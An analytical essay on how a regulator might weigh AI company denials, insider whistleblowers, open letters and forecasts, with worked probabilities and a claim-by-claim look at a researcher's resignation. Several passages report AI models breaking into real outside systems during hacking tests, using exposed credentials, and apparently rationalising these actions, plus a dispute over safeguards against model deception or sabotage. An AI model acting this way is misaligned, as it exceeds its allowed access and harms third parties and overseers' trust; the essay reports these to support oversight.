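The Admiralty code handles denials badly. Under the 2003 edition of STANAG 2511, a report gets a 5 ("improbable") if it contradicts information already on file, however weak that information is. Suppose an AI company announces in March that it ran every test it had promised, and an employee says in May that it skipped one. The employee's claim gets a 5. If the employee had spoken in February, the company's announcement would have got the 5 instead.

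This flaw will usually favour the company. AI companies publish their safety documents when they release a model, while insiders tend to speak later, often after they have left. A grader who followed the 2003 wording would mark down most dissenters only because they spoke after the company did.

The US Army's wording for a 5, or "improbable", doesn't depend on which statement came first. Once the insider's claim and the company's denial are both on file, each contradicts the other, so a grader who applied the wording literally could rate both improbable. That can't be right, because the company either ran the test or it didn't.

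A grader should treat the company's denial as a separate report, with its own letter and number, rather than as background for judging the insider's claim. To choose the number for each statement, the grader compares it with everything else on file, such as release dates, messages and test logs, but not with the other statement.

### The company as a source

A company has excellent access to facts about itself, because it owns the logs and can question everyone involved, but it also has a large stake in the answer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion.

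Unlike most insiders, a company has a long public record, so it doesn't start at F. A grader might give a company a C on its own safety testing because it has provided much valid information but has a reason to slant its account. The file on the skipped test might then show an F3 for the insider's claim and a C3 for the company's denial, so the reader can see that the question is open. Another grader could defend a B or a D for the company.

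A company can have good access to the facts and still not know the answer. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during hacking tests. The test machines were supposed to be offline, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed that they weren't. If an employee had reported the break-ins in June, Anthropic might have denied them sincerely and been wrong.

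A spokesperson usually passes on what someone else has said, so a company's denial is a second-hand report and can be no more reliable than the work of whoever checked the logs. A grader should therefore ask who at the company checked, what they looked at and when.

A current employee's post isn't an official statement, however senior the employee. When Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about AI, two research leaders still at Anthropic posted that they agreed with parts of it, but neither post counts as an admission by the company. One of the two, Samuel Marks, said his post was personal and not on Anthropic's behalf.

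### What a denial does to the probability

In the skipped-test example, the probability that the company skipped the test was 0.60 after the insider's report. The company now denies the claim. How much the denial should change that probability depends on how much more often an innocent company would deny the claim than a guilty one would.

Suppose a company that ran the test would deny skipping it with probability 0.95, and one that skipped it would deny this with probability 0.80, because it has little to lose from a false denial. Of 100 companies in this position, 60 skipped the test, and 48 of them deny it. The other 40 ran the test, and 38 of them deny skipping it. So 48 of the 86 denials are false, and a denial lowers the probability that the company skipped the test only from 0.60 to about 0.56.

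Now suppose that false denials bring serious punishment, so only 20% of guilty companies deny the claim, while 90% of innocent companies still do. Then 12 guilty companies and 36 innocent ones issue denials, and the probability that the claim is true falls to 0.25, even though the denial could be worded identically in both cases.

Punishment can also discourage honest denials. If a company's lawyers think any statement about safety could lead to a lawsuit, they may advise saying nothing even when the company ran the test. The table includes this case and shows what the regulator should believe if the company stays silent. All its figures are invented.

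| Situation | Would deny if it skipped the test | Would deny if it ran the test | Probability after a denial | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False denials cost little | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| False denials bring serious punishment | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Serious punishment, and cautious lawyers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

When a company can easily deny a claim, silence is more revealing than a denial, because nearly every innocent company would have denied it. But missing a reporter's deadline is weak evidence. The Associated Press's story on Coxon, also headlined *'Gambling with our lives'*, noted that Anthropic and OpenAI "did not immediately respond", which may mean only that nobody had approved a reply by that afternoon. If a company never comments on former employees, its silence shouldn't change the probability that the claim is true.

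### What a false statement could cost

The regulator can't observe how often guilty companies lie, but it can consider how serious the consequences of lying would be. The table ranks common kinds of official statement by those consequences, from mildest to most severe. The order is a judgement based on American law, and could differ in a particular case.

| Statement | Likely cost of a knowing lie | Main weakness as evidence |
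|---|---|---|
| Spokesperson's comment | Bad publicity if someone exposes it | Short, and the speaker may not know the facts |
| Blog post | The same, with more detail for employees to recognize as false | The company chooses what to include |
| System card (the document that describes a new model and its safety tests) | The same, plus possible penalties where a law requires the document | May summarize tests without giving the results in full |
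| Securities filing | Lawsuits by investors and action by the financial regulator | Covers what matters to investors, which may not include one test |
| Sworn testimony | Prosecution of the witness for perjury | Covers only the questions someone asked |

Sworn testimony comes last partly because the witness personally risks prison. A corporate fine may not deter the manager who approves a false denial, because the company pays it.

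California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies across this ranking because its rules depend on a statement's subject, not where it appears. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers developers of "frontier models", defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from these models or about how the developers manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such a statement about whether they follow their published safety framework, which sets out how they test for and will respond to such risks.

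So even a one-line comment to a reporter can break the law. If the company promised the skipped test in its framework, a knowingly false claim that it ran the test would violate the law. A false claim about a test for biased hiring advice probably wouldn't, because the law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

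The penalties are also weaker than those assumed in the second row of the earlier table. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would protect a spokesperson who repeated a manager's plausible lie. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

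A company might worry more about an investigation than about the fine, because investigators can demand internal messages. In late September 2026, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into how its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that July (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Yet the state had said that the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The law therefore doesn't require companies to report every serious event.

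A regulator might reasonably assume that 60% of guilty companies and 90% of innocent ones would issue a denial that SB 53 covers. The probability in the example would then fall from 0.60 to 0.50. That is a larger drop than an ordinary denial causes, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

Other laws may make false statements riskier. New York's RAISE Act bans materially false or misleading statements in developers' confidential reports to the state, including reports of serious incidents due within 72 hours, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). In June 2026 the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under state consumer-protection law and asked the court to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. The attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users, Action News Jax reported. If courts accept such claims, executives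 would have a personal reason to check a reassuring statement before making it.

### What exactly does the company deny?

Many denials don't contradict the accusation. The invented replies below could all appear under the news headline "Company denies skipping safety test".

| Reply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| "We take safety extremely seriously." | Everything |
| "The model completed our full testing process." | Whether the process still included the promised test |
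| "We are not aware of any skipped test." | Whether anyone looked |
| "We met all our commitments." | How the company interprets the commitment |
| "We ran the test on 3 March, and an outside firm has the results." | Very little, and a regulator can call the firm |

Only the last reply should count fully as a denial. The first should leave the probability at 0.60, since any company would say it. If a company could have given the last reply but chose a vaguer one, a regulator could fairly ask why. The vagueness is weak evidence of guilt, though, because press offices are often vague out of habit.

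A dispute from February 2026 shows how much the wording can matter. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety framework required. The framework called for protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage, once a model reached "high" cybersecurity risk. Altman had said GPT-5.3-Codex reached that level.

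OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that it didn't need the safeguards, but didn't claim to have used them. It read the framework as requiring them only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it had no definitive test for such independence, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

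A grader who recorded only "OpenAI denies the claim" would miss that the dispute was mainly about what OpenAI had promised. Anyone can form a view on that by reading the framework, but the judgement that the model lacked independence rests on tests that OpenAI chose and interpreted.

Qualifying phrases in a denial also need attention. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had not identified any other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of that incident. In the next point, it disclosed that its models had also used exposed passwords or keys to get into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. The statement was consistent, and OpenAI volunteered the details, but someone who quoted only the first sentence could easily misreport it as "OpenAI found no other break-ins".

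A company can also truthfully say that it follows its framework after removing the promise in question. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of AI companies' safety frameworks. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts of their revisions didn't clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and didn't mention 30% even in general terms. Weakened commitments went unannounced 70% of the time, compared with 52% for strengthened ones. These figures are approximate because a language model did the first round of coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

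Zhu also found nine cases where a company changed a document but kept the same version label or web address. To check a denial, a regulator needs the version that was in force when the company released the model. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a material change and a justification for it within 30 days, but it doesn't have to list what changed.

### Promises kept and broken

Several groups have assessed companies' records on their safety promises, but the scores mostly measure something else, so they are of limited use in setting a company's letter grade.

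*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence that each company had done what it said. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model), the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

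A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence from the company that it had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, and may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves and assumed it was true, so the scores can't show whether a company's statements are accurate. A company that described tests it never ran could still score well.

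The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine developers using a wider range of evidence up to June 2026, including a survey of the companies. The experts concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. They also called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the best overall grade was Anthropic's C+.

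The same index credited OpenAI with strong outside testing and a broad set of risk assessments, and Anthropic with leading the industry in transparency. Zhu notes that Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its main safety policy since version 2.2. The graders have interests too. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of the seven experts leads Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53.

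Dropping a pledge is also different from lying about a fact. A company may promise to pause, mean it, and change its mind when a competitor catches up. Such a reversal should make a regulator doubt the company's other promises, including a promise to run a particular test, so it belongs in the prior probability that the insider's claim is true. If broken pledges raised that prior from 0.20 to 0.30, the probability would be 0.72 after the insider's report and then 0.68 after a denial that carried little risk for the company. Lowering the company's letter grade for the same pledges would count them twice.

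The company's letter grade should depend on its past statements of fact, above all on denials that later evidence confirmed or refuted. Few such denials exist, and most concern subjects other than testing, such as the terms of employees' exit agreements.

### Admissions against interest

Companies sometimes say things that damage them. Lawyers call such a statement an admission against interest and tend to believe it, because few people would invent it. If the accused company in the example admitted skipping the test, the regulator could be almost certain that it had. If only 10% of guilty companies would confess, and perhaps one innocent company in 1,000 would do so by mistake, the likelihood ratio would be 100 and the probability of guilt would rise from 0.60 to 0.99.

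The two large disclosures of summer 2026 were both admissions of this kind, but Anthropic's is better evidence of candour because it had more chance of keeping its secret. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack and was reconstructing it, so outsiders might have traced it to OpenAI anyway. Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July followed a search of 141,006 test runs that it began after OpenAI's announcement. The two affected organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

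A company's admission should earn credit only for the part that damages the company. In its post, Anthropic also made claims that helped it. It said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend), and that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. A grader should treat such claims as ordinary statements from an interested source, even though they appear beside an admission.

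That caution would have been justified, because Anthropic withdrew this reading in a later assessment and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that excused their actions. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. This incident was from January 2026, while the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

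These corrections give reasons both to lower and to raise Anthropic's letter. Its first account was wrong on two important points, but it kept investigating, published what it found, and agreed to let METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, investigate with access to transcripts and staff. A grader could fairly raise Anthropic's grade for honesty about such incidents while becoming more careful with anything it announces within a week of discovering a problem. Neither change has much bearing on its statements about other subjects, such as its finances.

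### Can any accuser win?

Even when a routine denial lowers the probability by only four percentage points, a company has some protection from false accusers, mainly through a realistic estimate of how often such people are wrong. The report from the employee in a bitter pay dispute raised the probability only to 0.38, and a routine denial would lower it to 0.34. An anonymous poster who would make the claim whether or not it was true would leave the probability at 0.20, and the denial would lower it to 0.17.

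An innocent company can also offer much stronger evidence than a denial. Suppose a company that ran the test would show the regulator a dated log with probability 0.60, while one that hadn't would produce a convincing forgery with probability 0.02. Seeing the log would cut the probability that the insider's claim is true from 0.60 to about 0.05. The company can show the log in private, so it doesn't have to publish anything sensitive. If it had a good reason not to share the log even then, as it might with a test involving biological weapons, its refusal would be only weak evidence against it.

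Some accusations, such as that a company's leaders "don't care about safety", are too vague for the company to disprove with its logs. The regulator should then ask the accuser for a claim specific enough to disprove, such as that the company skipped a particular test on a particular model in a particular month. If the accuser can't provide one, the company's failure to disprove the general accusation shouldn't count against it.

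An insider who lies under oath risks prosecution, just as an executive does. A regulator that can take sworn statements can ask both to repeat their accounts under oath. If only one agrees, that may be better evidence than anything either has told the press.

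## When do several insiders count as independent confirmation?

Two insiders confirm each other only if neither got the story from the other and they didn't both get it from the same place. *From Unreliable Sources* reports that under the 2003 edition of STANAG 2511, a report gets a 1 if the grader can state "with certainty" that it comes from a different source than the information it matches. If the grader can't guarantee that, but earlier reports make the claim likely enough, the report gets a 2.

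The 2003 wording requires certainty that sources are independent, which is hard to establish for coworkers. If two employees say that the company skipped the test, and they may have discussed it, a grader who follows that wording should give the claim a 2 at best.

Tucker defines sources as independent when no information passes between them. They can still know each other, and one can even cause the other to speak. Suppose several witnesses have sworn one another to secrecy. An investigator persuades one to testify, then tells the others that someone has talked, but not what that person said. The others speak only because the first one did, yet their accounts are independent. An AI employee who comes forward after reading a colleague's interview provides weaker confirmation, because the employee has already seen what the colleague said. A regulator should then focus on what the second account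 adds to the interview.

### Two people who name the same unlikely detail

Tucker argues that two unreliable sources can together establish something that neither could establish alone. In Tucker's example, an intelligence officer asks a source for a seven-digit code. The source can't remember it, guesses, and warns that the guess could be anything. That guess is worthless on its own. But if a second source, who has had no contact with the first, guesses the same number, the chance of a coincidence is one in ten million. The officer still has to rule out more mundane explanations, such as both sources giving the phone number of a well-known taxi company.

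The argument works because two people are unlikely to give the same detail by chance. People who know nothing will often agree on a yes-or-no claim such as "the company skipped the test." Tucker calculates that it takes at least seven independent sources to bring the chance of random agreement on an even yes-or-no question below 1%. A regulator with only two insiders should therefore ask each of them separately for particulars, such as who cancelled the test and on what day. If both made up a date at random from the 20 or so working days in a month, they would match about one time in 20. Liars don't choose dates at random, though, and both might pick the day before the model's release because it makes a better story.

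Even a striking match shows only that the two accounts have a common origin, which could be the cancelled test itself or a rumour that included the date. Tucker would next trace how the information reached each person, including whether they had met or exchanged messages. Sources who dislike each other are more likely to be independent than friends are. Small contradictions also suggest that the information reached them separately, unless someone added the contradictions deliberately. A regulator who dismisses two insiders because they disagree about who was in the room may be discarding evidence that they didn't coordinate their accounts.

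### What a second insider adds

After the first insider's report, the probability that the company skipped the test was 0.60, or odds of 1.5. A second insider now makes the same claim. If this person is independent and as good a source as the first, the likelihood ratio is again 6:

- Revised odds: 1.5 × 6 = 9
- Revised probability: 9 / 10 = 0.90

But the regulator may think there is a one-in-two chance that the second insider is someone who merely repeats the first. Such a person would make the claim whether or not it was true, so the probability of hearing it from them is 1 in both cases:

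- If the company skipped the test: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65
- If the company ran the test: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525
- Likelihood ratio: 0.65 / 0.525 = about 1.24
- Revised odds: 1.5 × 1.24 = about 1.86
- Revised probability: 1.86 / 2.86 = 0.65

The drop is large for an even chance of repetition because, in this example, repeaters always speak and independent employees seldom do. Given 100 of each, all the repeaters make the claim, but only 20 of the independent employees do (18 of the 60 whose company skipped the test and two of the 40 whose company ran it). Five out of six second reports are therefore repeats.

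| Chance that the second insider is a repeater | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the company skipped the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 2.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

These are the chances before the second insider speaks. If the regulator still thinks there is an even chance of repetition after hearing the report, perhaps because it includes some new details, the answer is 0.75, midway between 0.60 and 0.90.

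### The same office, chat channel and beliefs

Insiders who read the same chat message may all be reporting one observation. If 30 people read the message cancelling the test, all 30 can confirm that it existed, but none of them knows from reading it whether a manager reinstated the test the next day. In the earlier example, the message had a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.71. More reports of the message can't raise the probability any further. A report from an engineer who checked the test log and found no entry could, because the engineer didn't rely on the message.

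Sharing an office is harder to account for because nobody records casual conversations. After a few weeks of them, an employee may no longer remember which parts of the story they saw and which they heard from colleagues. It helps to interview people early and ask how they know each thing they report.

Shared beliefs can produce agreement even when no information passes between the sources. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its intelligence service, Mossad, relied on Maronite Christian sources who said that the Lebanese would greet Israeli troops as liberators. As Tucker points out, the losing side in a civil war has an interest in drawing in a foreign power, so such sources will tend to agree without coordinating. At an AI company, safety researchers who already expect managers to cut corners might each see the same gap in the testing schedule and conclude that the company skipped a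 test. If that expectation raised the second insider's false-report rate from 0.05 to 0.15, the probability that their report is true would be 0.75 instead of 0.90.

So the best second witness is someone with the opposite bias. A product manager who thinks safety tests waste time, and is pleased the company dropped this one, would be more convincing than another worried researcher.

It can be hard to tell how many sources there are. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page document for the board that accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a "consistent pattern of lying". According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025),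 the document's screenshots about a dispute between Altman and another executive came from Murati, and Sutskever had never spoken to that executive. Counting Sutskever and Murati as two sources on that dispute would mean counting Murati twice.

Murati later testified on video that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony is better evidence than Sutskever's version of her complaints because she was describing her own experience. Sutskever can be a separate witness to what Altman told him personally, but not to what he learned from Murati.

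### One employee in several news stories

Three newspapers might report the skipped test and cite "a former employee", "a person familiar with the testing" and "a source close to the company". All three papers could have spoken to the same person, or two of them could have relied on the first. This is circular reporting, and it is how claims that came mostly from Curveball ended up attributed to multiple sources. A reader who treated the stories as coming from three independent insiders would raise the probability that the test was skipped from 0.20 to 0.98. If one person is behind all three stories, it should rise only to 0.60.

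Journalists can't compare their sources' names without breaking promises of confidentiality, but a regulator can compare their stories. A shared mistake, such as the same wrong name for a test, is good evidence of a single origin because there are many ways to get a name wrong. The regulator can also ask an insider which reporters they have talked to. Company denials should be counted the same way, so several articles quoting the same press statement count as one denial.

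Tucker also warns about "bottleneck" sources, who claim to pass on reports from a whole network of people. In Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*, a spy gets paid for reports from agents he invented. An insider who says that "everyone on the team knows" has given one report and, at best, the names of other people to contact.

### What a signature on an open letter attests

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees, 11 of them from OpenAI, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed. The letter doesn't accuse any company of skipping a particular test.

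The letter does make one factual claim that the signers could know first-hand, that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. But if the 11 from OpenAI had signed similar contracts, they are witnesses to much the same document, and a copy of it would be more useful than their signatures. The letter also says that "some of us" fear retaliation, without identifying them.

Six of the 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI but only two of the seven who had left. Fear of an employer would produce this pattern, though the numbers are very small. Readers can't check what the anonymous signers had access to or whether they were relying on the named ones, so an outside grader would have to give each an F.

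The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had many more signers. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. A copy of its website from 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026) lists 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324, according to the software developer Willison.

Treating 1,300 insiders' signatures as independent evidence of what goes on inside the companies gives absurd results. Even if each signature had a likelihood ratio of only 1.01, which is almost worthless, the combined ratio would be more than 400,000.

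The signers share an opinion, and a fairly broad one. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thezvi points out that the wording allowed people to sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether to slow down now. In the comments on the website, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace wasn't yet dangerous, while Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race". In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a Google engineer, says that he signed simply because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He may well be right, but people can sincerely believe in a risk without having seen anything that outsiders haven't.

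A signature may not even mean agreement with the text. After Sutskever helped to remove Altman, he signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Fortune (2026) reported his testimony that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, so his signature did not mean that he now thought Altman honest.

Signing in 2026 also carried little risk for many employees, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. The 2024 signers were criticizing their current or former employers, so each of their signatures is probably better evidence of conviction.

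The signatures weren't separate decisions either. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge", which requires people to see one another's names. That is sensible for a petition, but it makes the signatures poor corroboration. Adding the two letters together would also count some people twice, since Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler signed both. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed in July, so Hubinger's support for Coxon's warning in September wasn't fully independent.

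Only 70 of the signers on akrolsmir's list left comments, and few of those comments describe anything the signer had seen. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining (the first main stage of training a model) at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of the work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, wrote that he no longer writes code and instead gives Claude high-level instructions. These two comments are stronger evidence of how far Anthropic has automated its research than a thousand signatures without comments, although both also make the company's product look good. Hadfield's comment is the closest to the skipped-test claim. He wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI puts pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. A regulator should ask him for specific examples and when they happened.

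The letter is better evidence of how widely employees hold the opinion. thezvi reproduces a count from 28 July in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on another insider

Documents and outside records usually corroborate an employee's claim better than a second employee does, if they don't come from the first employee. The table ranks these types of corroboration for the claim that a company skipped a promised test. The order is a judgement and would change for a different claim.

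| Evidence | What it could establish | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs that a regulator takes from the company's systems | Whether the test ran, and when | Another team may have run it under a different name |
| Emails that the company had to produce as court exhibits | Who cancelled the test and why | Someone may have reinstated it later |
| Records of an outside firm hired to run the test | Whether the firm received the model and tested it | The company may have run the test itself |
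| A contract containing the promise | What the company had to do | It doesn't show what the company did |
| A screenshot from the insider | The wording of a message, if it is genuine | It is only as reliable as the insider until someone authenticates it |
| A new test by outsiders | How the model behaves now | It doesn't show whether the company tested the model before release |

The same email can appear in two rows, once as a screenshot from the insider and once as a court exhibit. The screenshot adds little to what the insider has already said, but the exhibit comes from the company, which had a strong reason to challenge the email if it was fake.

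An authenticated document can also replace an insider's report instead of adding to it. If the insider's only reason for believing the company skipped the test was the cancellation message, a regulator who obtains the message should go back to the prior of 0.20 and apply the message's ratio of 10, which gives 0.71. Applying that ratio to the 0.60 would count the message twice and give 0.94.

### What colleagues' silence shows

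Companies sometimes point out that nobody else has supported an accuser. This is evidence in their favour only if colleagues would have spoken up had the accusation been true.

At the rates in the example, an employee who knows whether the test ran would stay silent with probability 0.70 if the company skipped it and 0.95 if the company ran it. One silent colleague lowers the probability that the company skipped the test from 0.60 to about 0.53. Ten silent colleagues would lower it to 0.07 if each decided separately.

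But colleagues often have the same reasons to keep quiet. Quartz reported in 2024 that strict confidentiality agreements bound OpenAI's employees, and that those who refused to sign lost their equity. According to the 2024 letter, ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signers weren't yet regulated. The table uses invented figures to show two ways such pressures could work.

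| Situation | Probability after one colleague stays silent | After ten stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rates as in the example | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Fear makes each colleague five times less likely to speak, truthfully or not | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| There is a one-in-two chance that an agreement silences everyone | 0.57 | 0.49 |

In the last row, a tenth colleague's silence adds almost no evidence, for the same reason that a tenth employee repeating a rumour adds almost none. All ten could be silent because of the same contract. Colleagues may also see no need to risk speaking once somebody else has.

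Not signing an open letter is even weaker evidence. About 90% of Anthropic's staff hadn't signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening of its release, but many may not have read it yet, and others may have agreed but preferred not to sign a petition.

A regulator can make silence more informative by interviewing the testing team privately, with legal protection. A colleague who then says "I was there and we ran the test" has given their own report, which the regulator can check. An innocent company can help by releasing its employees from any agreement that stops them talking about the test. A company that refuses can't fairly cite their silence in its defence.

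## Can a warning or a forecast be graded like a report of fact?

A warning or a forecast can be graded only partly like a report of fact. If an insider says the company skipped a test in March, the claim is already true or false, and a regulator can look for the log. Whether the company is reckless depends on what counts as reckless, and nobody can check a forecast that the next model will be dangerous until that model exists. People who resign in public often make all three kinds of claim at once, and a single grade for the whole statement hides the differences between them.

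Under NATO's STANAG 2511, "the distinction between fact and interpretation must always be clearly indicated". Icard, who quotes this passage, argues that the Admiralty code gives officers no way to indicate it. Neither the letter nor the number records what kind of statement the source made, so a description of a test log and an opinion about the chief executive can both be graded B2.

Icard also blames officers' confusion about what the levels mean. That seems less important, because an officer can write "this is the source's opinion" above a paragraph without knowing exactly how a 3 differs from a 4. Icard doesn't cite an experiment that asked officers to sort facts from interpretations, so it isn't clear how badly they would do.

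The nine message types that Icard favours don't help much with warnings. One type covers statements too vague to be true or false, and an honest source who makes such a statement ranks second of the nine, above an honest source who makes a precise claim and gets it wrong. A forecaster who expected to be graded this way would have a good reason to stay vague, for example by never giving a date.

A grader can follow NATO's rule by splitting the statement into separate claims and labelling each one before grading anything.

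### Jacob Coxon's resignation, claim by claim

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The table gives illustrative grades to five of his claims. The letter is F for all five because Coxon had no public record of earlier reports to check.

| Claim | Kind of statement | Possible grade | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
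| He spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Observation | F2 | Contracts, or a word from both employers |
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone | Observation of what colleagues say, and an inference about what they think | F1 for some senior staff at Anthropic, F3 for the industry | A confidential staff survey |
| Many at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" the stakes | Judgement about colleagues | F3 | The same survey at both companies |
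| Neither company is acting responsibly | Judgement | F6 | An agreed standard, then evidence that a company broke it |
| Superhuman systems are coming soon | Forecast | F6 | Events, once someone has set a date and a test |

The claim about his jobs is the easiest to check, though its wording could mislead. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. That fits his statement that he left two months before his shares would have vested, since vesting requires six months of employment. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined in July and critics who say he stayed six weeks. By any of these accounts, he knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic.

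Coxon had to infer what his colleagues believed from what they said. His best evidence is that executives and senior researchers tone down their views for the press and "express fear privately". He didn't name any of them in his posts, so a vetter would want to know who said what, and when. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon acknowledged he wasn't revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believe.

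His claims about the two companies are also somewhat hard to reconcile. He says that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone, but also that many at OpenAI have not taken in the stakes. Perhaps those employees accept the risk in principle and don't think about it at work, or perhaps the broader claim was mainly about Anthropic. A few minutes of questioning would probably clear this up.

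Coxon's statement that "neither company is acting responsibly" was a warning about what competition would lead to, not a report of a skipped test. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company might have to "skip steps in the oversight process". Amrith Ramkumar, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed him, gave a similar account in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), saying that Coxon had concluded that no private company could do this work safely.

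Coxon's concession about Anthropic deserves more weight than his accusation, because it weakened his own case.

To grade the accusation, a regulator would need a standard, such as whether each company slowed down after its models broke into outside systems that summer. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, but the Associated Press, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, says they paused some evaluations, which would set them back much less. A regulator would have to establish what they paused before deciding whether they had acted responsibly.

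Coxon forecast that "these will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". Taken literally, "anything" makes the forecast false if a single computer withstands an attack, while "soon" means that no date could prove it wrong. Other insiders expect much the same, but that doesn't justify grading the forecast a 2, because predictions about the same unknown future can't confirm one another.

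Coxon was a little more specific in interviews. Ramkumar said Coxon was talking about major risks "late next year or the year after". Coxon also told WIRED that colleagues have called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). A grader could assess that as a report of what colleagues say without judging whether they are right. Outsiders can also test one observation in the posts now, that AI progress is not slowing.

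### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

Two researchers still at Anthropic replied within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. He added that senior employees are generally the most concerned.

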